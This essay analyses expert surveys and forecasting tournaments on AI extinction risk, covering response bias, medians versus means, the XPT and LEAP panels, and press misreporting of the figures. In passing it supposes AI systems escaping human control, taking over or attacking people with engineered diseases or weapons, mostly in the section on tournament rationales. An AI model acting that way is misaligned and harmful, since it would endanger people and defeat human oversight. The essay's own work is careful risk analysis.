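AI Impacts' 15 percent response rate counts everyone who answered at least one question, so neither UCL figure is directly comparable. The fairest comparison counts only people who reached the end, which gives about 14 percent for the ESPAI and 5 percent for the UCL survey. The ESPAI's higher rate is probably due partly to the $50 payment, since the UCL team paid nothing. The UCL team also wrote to a wider range of people, some of whom may have seen less reason to reply.

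But a higher response rate removes less bias than one might expect:

error in the mean = share who didn't respond × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)

If respondents averaged 5 points more than non-respondents, the survey's average would be too high by 4.3 points at a response rate of 15 percent and by 4.8 points at 4 percent. The difference between the two groups matters far more than the difference between these response rates. A survey with the lower rate could easily be more accurate if its invitation appealed equally to people of every opinion.

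A large sample doesn't make the respondents representative either, because it only reduces the role of chance. Karanam describes the UCL survey as the largest international survey of AI researchers to date, with respondents in more than 90 countries. That range is reassuring about geography. Grace criticises the UCL team's choice of population as opaque. This seems harsh, because drawing names at random from people who had published in four subject categories is about as easy to understand as inviting everyone from six venues.

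### What other groups answer

Surveys of other groups show how much the results can depend on who is asked. All figures in the table are percentages, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Group | Outcome | Median | Mean | Share with high answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors, 2019 | Extremely bad outcome | 2 | – | – |
| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | 5 | 9 | 38 (at least 10%) |
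| Forecasters of AI progress in 2025 | Extremely bad outcome | – | – | about 75 (over 10%) |
| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5 | 14.4 | 41 (at least 10%) |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25 | 34 | – |

The 2019 median from Zhang and colleagues raises the most doubt about the ESPAI. It is lower, though it comes from much the same population, as we would expect if AI Impacts attracts worried respondents. But it is only weak evidence of bias, because the 2019 survey also used a less demanding definition of the technology, which may have made the machines seem less dangerous.

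The forecasters come from a contest to predict AI progress in 2025, which the research organisation Epoch AI has reviewed. Three quarters of them put the chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction above 10 percent. In the ESPAI, only 38 percent put it at 10 percent or more, so the gap would be wider if both figures used the same threshold. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030, and 90 percent expected it by 2040. Epoch AI describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals whose outlook is fairly common within the AI safety community. People who enter such a contest select themselves by their interest in AI progress, much as respondents would in an unpaid survey whose title revealed its topic.

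The highest answers come from a summit on existential risk. Its organisers describe the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in the field, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median was 25 percent, five times the ESPAI median for a similar question with a similar deadline. Their mean was 34 percent, or 1.4 times their median, while the mean for the ESPAI's 100-year question was 2.9 times its median. The choice between mean and median therefore matters much less in a group where high answers are common.

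The headline "Experts put the risk at 25 percent" would be accurate for these 59 people. They have studied the danger more closely than most conference authors, but many chose their careers because they already thought it was serious. Even so, the summit didn't represent everyone who works on existential risk. One reader of the results pointed out that people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Pause AI, who are among the most alarmed, belong to separate circles.

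The summit also allows a more realistic test of how much AI safety researchers could have distorted the ESPAI. If the 10.3 percent of respondents who had thought a great deal about the subject answered the 100-year question like the summit's leaders, with a mean of 34 percent, then removing them would lower the ESPAI mean from 14.4 percent to 12.2. That would still be more than twice the median.

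In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field deliberately surveyed people from both groups. This is a sensible way to study why people disagree, but it makes the overall results depend on how many people from each group took part. The 78 percent who thought technical researchers should be concerned therefore can't be taken as the share of AI researchers in general who think so.

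The same caution applies to the survey that Sandle reported on in November 2026, in which a majority favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That conclusion requires only a sizeable number of worried researchers, so it would hold even with considerable non-response bias. Much less bias could make it false that *most* AI researchers want a slowdown. If 55 percent of respondents favoured one, and researchers who favoured one were 1.5 times as likely to reply as those who didn't, the true share would be 45 percent.

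Majority support for slowing down also does not imply any particular probability of extinction. A researcher who puts that risk at 1 percent may still want a slower pace because of jobs or misinformation. Others may oppose a slowdown despite putting the risk at 20 percent, because they fear that less careful developers would take the lead.

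## What forecasting tournaments found, and whose forecasts deserve weight

The answers from leaders at the 2026 summit and from the ESPAI's conference authors are hard to compare, because the two groups answered somewhat different questions more than two years apart. A forecasting tournament allows a cleaner comparison, since everyone gets the same questions, definitions and deadlines. In the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3 percent.

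### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute invited specialists in the risks being forecast and superforecasters, whose good records were on short-term questions. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists among the 169 participants. Those two numbers must be swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI.

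Over the tournament's four stages, participants made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams. Each team wrote a rationale summarizing its members' main arguments for high and low forecasts. Unlike ESPAI respondents, participants had months to argue and change their minds.

Tournaments usually reward people for being right, which can't work for extinction because no one would be alive to receive the reward. For dates after 2030, the institute instead used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. If the specialists' median is 3 percent, someone who believes the risk is 0.1 percent but predicted a median of 3 beats someone who believes it is 3 percent but predicted a median of 10. The method rewards knowing what other people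 think, which is a sign of good judgement only if careful people tend to arrive at similar answers. The institute also gave prizes for good rationales.

Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the tournament, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the institute split existential catastrophe into two questions (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). *Extinction* included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. *Catastrophe* meant the death of at least 10 percent of the world's people within five years. Neither question mentions disempowerment, so a future in which billions of people live under the control of machines would count towards the ESPAI's direct questions but not the tournament's. This should make the tournament's answers lower, though nobody knows by how much.

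The institute reports the median of each group, which suits answers this widely spread. Seven people answered exactly zero. Among the remaining superforecasters and AI specialists, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from about one in a million to 37 percent, according to a reader who worked through the published forecasts. A mean would depend mostly on the few people at the top of that range, and a pooling rule based on logarithms would fail on the seven zeros.

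### An eightfold gap between groups

The table shows the median probabilities, in percent, that Hadshar gives for the two groups.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35 | 5 | 12 |

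The specialists' median forecast for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 37 for extinction by 2050 and to eight by 2100, although the difference in percentage points grows.

Most of the gap between specialists and superforecasters on extinction by 2100 comes from their disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. The specialists' median for catastrophe is 5.6 times the superforecasters'. The specialists' median for extinction is a quarter of their median for catastrophe, while the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth of theirs. This difference widens the gap by a further factor of only 1.4.

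The tournament report by Karger and colleagues also gives medians for other specialists. Nuclear and biological specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2 percent, and people who study existential risk in general put it at 4.75 percent. The self-selection that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect can't easily explain why the nuclear and biological specialists' median was still five times the superforecasters', because these specialists didn't choose a career in AI.

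The headline figure is eight times as high for AI specialists as for superforecasters, and twelve and a half times as high for general existential-risk specialists. In the 2023 ESPAI, the mean answer to a question was never more than 3.2 times the median. On that comparison, the choice of group matters much more than the choice of statistic. But the mean can be a much larger multiple of the median when the median is tiny. If three of the 88 superforecasters had answered 40 percent, their group's mean would have been at least 1.5 percent, four times its median.

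The AI specialists' figure of 3 percent is also rough, because it is the median of only 29 answers to the extinction question. The 95 percent interval for that median runs from the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest.

Some other forecasters with good records think AI is more dangerous than the superforecasters do. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a successful forecasting group, put the chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100 at 25 percent. A takeover needn't kill everyone, which explains some of the gap between this figure and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction, but surely not all of it.

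Press coverage in 2023 focused on the gap between the two groups. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes The Economist, which reported that superforecasters gave a 2.1 percent chance of catastrophe and a 0.38 percent chance of extinction, while AI experts gave 12 and 3 percent. This is better than most reporting on the ESPAI, because readers can see that the answer depends on who is asked and what counts as a disaster. However, The Economist attributed the lower figures to "the median superforecaster" and the higher ones to "AI experts", which makes the experts sound unanimous.

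A headline could accurately say that the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI below half a percent, or that they would put the next dollar into AI risk. They considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, though only half as likely to cause a catastrophe. Both superforecasters and specialists gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The one exception was a question that asked participants to imagine a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes and to divide $50 billion from scratch. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters answered that question by putting nuclear risk first and AI second.

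### Why debate didn't close the gap

The organisers expected months of argument to bring the groups closer together, and Karger and colleagues call the groups' failure to converge the tournament's most puzzling result. The team rationales show that participants had heard the main arguments. Those with low estimates argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. Those with high estimates replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies nobody has invented yet, and that it might need to succeed only once. Participants also disagreed about whether companies would hand critical systems to AI and whether regulation would keep up.

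Part of the dispute was about when powerful AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters and about two dozen AI specialists estimated the risk of extinction assuming that, by 2070, AI can replace human labour cheaply or transform the economy just as deeply.

| Extinction risk | Superforecasters (%) | AI specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, no assumption | 0.225 | 2 |
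| By 2100, assuming such AI by 2070 | 1 | 6 |
| By 2200, assuming such AI by 2070 | 3 | 7 |

The first row differs from the earlier figures because it covers only people who answered the later survey. Assuming that the machines will exist reduces the ratio of the specialists' median to the superforecasters' from nine to six, so the two groups still disagree about how dangerous those machines would be. The ratio falls to three when both groups instead assume a year in which the world economy grows at least 15 percent beyond its previous peak.

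Debate did change minds on at least one other question, the cost of the largest AI training run. Specialists began with much higher forecasts than superforecasters, but lowered them after a discussion in which some participants argued that costs were stable at around $10 million. By 2024, leading companies were spending well over $100 million on single runs, so the debate had made the specialists' forecasts less accurate. Agreement between the two groups would therefore not have shown that their forecasts were right.

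In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

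The participants discussed the arguments at length and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. Neither side moved far towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point.

Such questions are hard to find because the two camps must forecast them differently. If both camps give an event a 30 percent chance of happening by 2030 and it happens, an onlooker has no reason to move towards either. If the concerned camp had given it 60 percent and the sceptics 20, the event would triple the odds that the concerned camp is right. In the XPT, people who disagreed sharply about 2100 often made similar forecasts for 2030.

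In Vox in March 2024, Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement can't be due to a lack of information or of exposure to other views, because the study supplied plenty of both. That goes a little too far, because the institute picked these 22 people for their strong disagreement, and most people with strong views on the subject have already met the other side's arguments. People who had never thought about it might have changed their minds more. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the version of the study published in *Risk Analysis*, presents it as an exploration of the "limits" of such collaboration.

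The two camps agreed much more closely about the distant future. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes this result as one of the most thought-provoking. The result suggests that many sceptics doubt that the danger will arrive quickly more than they doubt that it exists, although the broader definition also makes agreement easier. One concerned reader objected that the narrower definition covers only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he expects, since the economy and the population could survive most of them.

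Any summary of all 22 answers together would mean little. If every concerned participant answered higher than every sceptic, the overall median would be halfway between the sceptics' highest answer and the concerned group's lowest. It would depend on those two answers alone and could change a lot if either participant were replaced.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both were more accurate than educated members of the public. This removes the simplest argument for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, which is that they are generally better forecasters than the specialists.

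The results give some support to reporting medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation compared with individual performance. It found weak evidence that the medians beat a rule predicting no change, and no evidence that they beat a rule extending past trends. These simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, whereas AI has changed quickly.

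Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both groups underestimated progress on the standard tests MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long texts).

More recent forecasts show the same error. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had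 passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours 80% of the time, but it could already do so in April.

Conference authors have not forecast AI progress in mathematics any better. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Grace and colleagues had warned that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it.

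Todd's review contains fewer independent pieces of evidence than its number of examples suggests. Benchmark scores, task lengths and revenue all rise when models improve, so one mistaken belief about the pace of progress makes a forecaster wrong on every question. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so they weren't too cautious about everything.

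### From AI progress to extinction

It is tempting to conclude that if superforecasters were too low on AI progress, they must also be too low on extinction. To see how far that follows, it helps to split the risk into two factors:

P(extinction) ≈ P(powerful AI arrives in time) × P(extinction if it does)

The errors on benchmarks are evidence about the first factor. If the superforecasters underestimated it, their figure for extinction by 2100 should go up. Their median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. This suggests that if they were entirely wrong about timing, their estimate would increase between four and five times but still be below the specialists' unconditional 2 percent.

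The second factor depends on whether people can control such systems, whether the systems would have any reason to attack, and whether anyone could survive an attack. Coding benchmarks and revenue figures don't test beliefs about these questions, and a forecaster could have predicted every model release to the month and still be wrong about them. After so many surprises, the superforecasters might reasonably revise their estimate of this factor too, but the surprises don't indicate whether they should raise or lower it.

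The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk. This weakens an earlier argument for the lower figures, which relied on reciprocal scores, a measure of how well people predicted others' answers. In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores tended to give low estimates. Among the best-scoring fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent for 16 superforecasters and 0.24 percent for five AI specialists. Hadshar wrote that this would justify giving more weight to the low estimates if reciprocal scores correlated with accuracy in general. She also pointed out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

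But 38 questions are too few to rule out every useful difference. Extinction forecasts differ mainly at very low probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good general forecasting record is little evidence of accuracy there.

The records justify trusting AI specialists more than superforecasters about how quickly AI will improve, but not adopting either group's probability of extinction. A reader who sees no reason to prefer one group can average the two medians to get 1.7 percent, which at least avoids implying a preference. Anyone who reports only one median should name the group it came from.

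### A vote share reported as a probability

Since June 2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public about AI. Its repeated questions will eventually show whose forecasts were accurate. One of its first results shows how a number's meaning can change between the questionnaire and the report.

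Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose this scenario in 2030 as the one most like the world, and the average expert's answer was 23 percent. The institute's report described this as a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely resemble the scenario. That is a different quantity, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the votes is different from a 55 percent chance that the candidate will win.

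Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked out how much it could matter. Take an expert who sees a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she expects 90 percent of the panel to say so, and if it isn't, she expects 20 percent to say so anyway. The share she should expect is:

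0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36 percent

Her answer is 13 points higher than her probability. Running the sum backwards gives a more striking result. If experts expected those same voting patterns, an answer of 23 percent would imply only about a 4 percent chance of rapid progress:

(23 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20) ≈ 0.04

The scoring rule determines whether an expert's best answer is her mean or her median, before anyone summarises the answers. LEAP penalises squared error, so she should give her mean expectation, 36 percent. If it penalised absolute error, she should give her median instead, which is 20 percent because the panel's vote has a 77 percent chance of being 20 percent.

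Probably few panellists did such calculations. The question was three and a half pages long and mostly described the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some panellists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, as the first version of the report assumed, and others a share of votes, but nobody can now tell which answers are which.

The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers defended the question. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question could never be scored, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Karger added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted both points and noted that the criticism concerned one question out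 of 18. But that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, so it was among the most likely to be quoted. titotal suggests also asking for the panellists' own probabilities, which would add one question.

### The panel's 2026 figures for catastrophe

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about the risk of a catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10 percent of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two of the scenarios but has no figures for extinction.

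| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 (%) | By 2050 (%) | By 2100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08 | 1 | 2 |
| Rapid | 1 | 5 | 10 |

A writer could truthfully report the risk for this century as either 2 percent or 10 percent, as long as they say that the first figure assumes slow AI progress and the second assumes rapid progress. Combining the figures requires the probability of each scenario, which the earlier question failed to measure. If all progress short of rapid counts as slow, a 23 percent chance of rapid progress gives a risk by 2100 of 3.8 percent, and a 4 percent chance gives 2.3 percent. AI still advances in the slow scenario, which includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. Bouchard considered that far too ambitious for a baseline.

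Superforecasters sound more worried than experts when asked about AI harms less severe than extinction. LEAP also asked about an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70 percent chance, the median expert 62 percent, and the general public 35 percent. Superforecasters expect serious accidents and attacks, but mainly doubt that these will grow into something that kills a large part of humanity.

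MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how high estimates can be when catastrophe is defined more loosely. Its 272 experts used the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's median expert gave a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030, even if progress is rapid. Both results could appear under the headline "experts estimate the risk of AI catastrophe", and readers couldn't tell from it that the two panels were considering different disasters.

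## What readers take from each summary

Most people learn about these surveys from a headline or a sentence in a news story, which usually gives only one number. When AI Impacts released the 2023 results in January 2024, several outlets reported the median of 5 percent as something other than a median.

### How 5 percent appeared in the press

Felton (2024) called the median a mean in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, published on the science news site IFLScience. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median as an estimate the researchers shared, and its opening sentence attached the number to the wrong question. The table shows the published wordings beside the results.

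| Outlet | Published wording | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Felton | "The mean prediction put the odds at 5 percent" | The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent |
| Felton, on the 100-year question | "the same mean prediction" | The median was 5 percent and the mean 14.4 percent |
| Gizmodo, headline | "Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance" of extinction | The middle answer was 5 percent, for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
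| Gizmodo, opening sentence | "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity" | On the loss-of-control question, the median was 10 percent |
| Gizmodo, caption | "Some researchers gave at least a 10% chance" | On the loss-of-control question, 51.4 percent of respondents did |
| Gizmodo, on the optimists | "roughly half" see "a non-zero possibility of human extinction" | 48 percent of them gave the worst outcome at least 5 percent |

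Felton's slip matters to a reader who wants to use the mean as a pooled probability, because the figure in the article is less than a third of the real one. The article contains a clue to the mistake, since Felton also quotes the shares of respondents at the 10 percent threshold. On the general question, 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The mean could be as low as 5 percent only if nearly all of them had answered exactly 10 and nearly everyone else had answered close to zero. The quotation also repeats Grace and colleagues' phrase "greater than 10 percent", so their slip about people who answered exactly 10 reached the public as well.

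Some coverage mistook the median estimate for a share of researchers and reported that about 5 percent of them saw a high chance of extinction. At least a quarter of those who answered the general question put the chance at 19 percent or more, which most people would call high, so the real share is several times larger.

Most of these errors make researchers sound less worried than their answers were, so bad reporting of these surveys isn't always alarmist. But when people repeated the claim that half of researchers see at least a 10 percent risk, their errors mostly made researchers sound more worried. The only change in Gizmodo's story that clearly makes the result more frightening is the omission of "disempowerment".

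Academic papers can also be unclear about the number. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, correctly attribute the 5 percent to the median respondent, but then write that this estimate "is now referred to as 'p(doom)'". That term is shorthand for anyone's probability of an AI catastrophe, but a reader could easily take the sentence to mean that the field has agreed on a p(doom) of 5 percent.

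Kelsey Piper's Vox article "Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created" did better by reporting how widely the answers were spread, including the quarter of the 2022 respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. In the newsletter version, *expert survey on ai risk*, Piper (2024) says that it is reasonable to look to experts, but that even the most respected researchers disagree with one another and are "radically uncertain" about the future. The spread of answers shows the disagreement but not the uncertainty, since respondents who were all completely sure of their answers could produce the same spread.

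### Which forecast gets cited

Researchers who cite the survey also choose which figures to report. Adamczewski checked the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave at least one of the two forecasts for human-level AI, of which six gave only the date for machines that can do every task (2047), one gave both dates, and none gave only the date for every occupation (2116).

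The sample is small, but all six authors who quote a single date chose the earlier one. If such authors were equally likely to choose either date, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 percent. A 95 percent confidence interval for the share who prefer the earlier date runs from 54 to 100 percent. So these authors probably do tend to prefer the earlier date, but the share who do could be anything from a slight majority to all of them.

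That calculation treats the articles as a random sample, but they aren't one. Google Scholar's ranking determined their order, all 20 date from the first year after the preprint, and two seem to be versions of the same paper, neither of which gives any numbers. The count also can't show why authors prefer the earlier date. Some may want AI to sound close, some may find that "every task" fits the definition in their own work, and some may have copied the figure from someone else. Adamczewski notes that the survey's authors gave both dates equal prominence, which at least suggests that the imbalance arose among the people citing them.

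Only one of the 20 articles is listed as giving the extinction risk without a timeline, so we can't tell from the count whether academics prefer the median, the mean or the threshold share for extinction risk.

### September 2026: individuals beside surveys

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned over the danger. The coverage shows how reporters present a probability when it comes from one quotable person instead of a survey.

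CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept Hubinger's number in the headline but left out the decade. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed his estimate with those of Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but cited no survey of researchers. Amanda Shendruk's newsletter article *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) included a table of five well-known people's figures and a chart of the XPT forecasts. It quoted the ESPAI survey paper for its warning that experts are often poor forecasters, rather than for its results.

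Shendruk's comparison is useful because the two displays differ so much. Four of the five people in her table put the risk at 10 percent or higher, and two put it above 80 percent. In the XPT, the highest group median was 4.75 percent, although answers in nearly every group ranged from zero to about 75 percent. A reader who saw only the table would probably think the typical expert's estimate was much higher than it is, because people become known for their p(doom) partly by having a striking one.

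She concludes that neither display deserves any trust, because taking the median of experts' hunches still produces only a hunch. Even so, the chart gives a better picture of what experts think than the table does.

Individual estimates also change as writers repeat them. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then restates it as "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four. Her table defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei's as 10 to 25 percent. Axios reports that Amodei gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which needn't mean extinction. Musk's figure appears as "around 20%" in one Axios article, "as high as 20%" in the other, and 10 to 30 percent in Shendruk's table.

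The ESPAI would have given readers some context for Hubinger's number. On the 100-year question, which covers a period ten times as long as his, 59 percent of respondents gave a probability below 10 percent. His estimate was therefore well above what most of the surveyed researchers said in 2023, though AI has advanced a great deal since then and some of them may now agree with him.

Placing a survey beside individual estimates of extinction risk doesn't help readers if the survey measured something else. The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* is about human extinction, but its chart shows experts' estimates for catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. These range from 12.8 percent for false information to 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities. A reader who took them as extinction estimates would conclude that false information has about a one in eight chance of killing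 everyone by 2030, which is implausible.

The chart's figures come from the MIT study of 272 experts, which defines catastrophe more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two figures for dangerous capabilities that are easy to confuse: a 21.5 percent probability of harm, and the 21.6 percent of experts who listed dangerous capabilities among the three risks that concerned them most. The figures also come from different groups, because experts rated likelihood only for risks in their own field, while everyone chose three top concerns.

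### What experiments show about readers

No published experiment seems to have given readers the median, the mean and the threshold share from the same AI survey and compared what they understood from each. The closest studies look at either AI headlines without survey statistics or statistics about other subjects, so any conclusion from them about extinction surveys is an inference.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each group read five headlines with opening lines about either AI's existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone.

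Existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but this increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. These effects are small, given that people read five alarming headlines in a row. If the subject of the headlines shifts ratings by only about a quarter of a point, the choice between "5 percent" and "16 percent" in one headline may shift them less. But a rating scale is a crude measure here, since someone's estimate could rise from 5 to 16 percent without changing their rating.

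Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for Shendruk's claim that talk of extinction makes people worry less about the harm AI does today. In their second experiment, existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but the effect fell just short of significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the effect was slightly positive and could have been chance.

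The March 2026 survey at Harvard measured the effect of a talk and discussion lasting about an hour. Among 89 people who answered before and after, the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject, and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. The survey had no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. But if the pattern is real, people who know these surveys only from headlines may be the easiest to influence.

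A verbal label can hide a large difference between two estimates. The questionnaire in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* described everything from 5 to 20 percent as "unlikely". That label would cover both the ESPAI's median of 5 percent and its mean of 16.2 percent, although the mean is more than three times the median.

Studies of other risks have had mixed results on whether showing a range makes a danger seem greater. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites work by Johnson and Slovic in which people perceived more risk when shown a range than when shown a single estimate. In another of their studies, people regarded the upper limit as the most reliable figure. But *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites three studies that found no significant difference in perceived risk between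 a range and a single probability.

If readers of AI surveys also trust the upper limit most, they might remember 19 percent from a report that gives the median and adds that a quarter of researchers answered 19 percent or more. The fuller report would then be more alarming than the median alone. Nobody has tested this for AI, and the conflicting results from other fields are a reason not to assume it.

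In one of those three studies, Dieckmann and colleagues described a hypothetical terrorist attack. Participants perceived more risk when the stated probability was higher and when a narrative accompanied it. Both the scenarios and the statistic in an article about extinction may therefore affect how much risk readers perceive.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a number less. In spring 2020 they showed 10,519 people in 12 countries a statement that about 17 percent of people in their seventies who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. One group saw only that statement, another also saw "range between 10% and 34%", and a third also read that there was some uncertainty and the percentage "could be somewhat higher or lower".

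The numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered both. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, a numerical range had the same minimal effect when the statistics were projections of future deaths. This matters for AI forecasts because readers might have judged uncertainty about the future differently.

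For reporters, this suggests that writing "experts disagree" may reduce readers' trust more than giving the actual figures would. The parallel isn't exact, because the 10 to 34 percent range described uncertainty about one estimate, while the ESPAI's spread comes from disagreement between people. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* separates these situations by asking people to compare two experts who give the same wide range with two who give precise but different numbers. Readers may accept uncertainty from the first pair but conclude that one of the second pair must be wrong.

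Some readers do take uncertainty as a bad sign about the experts. In studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25 to 49 percent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Johnson also found that people often blamed uncertainty on experts' self-interest or incompetence. Readers could easily suspect the same of researchers who work for AI companies or depend on AI safety funding.

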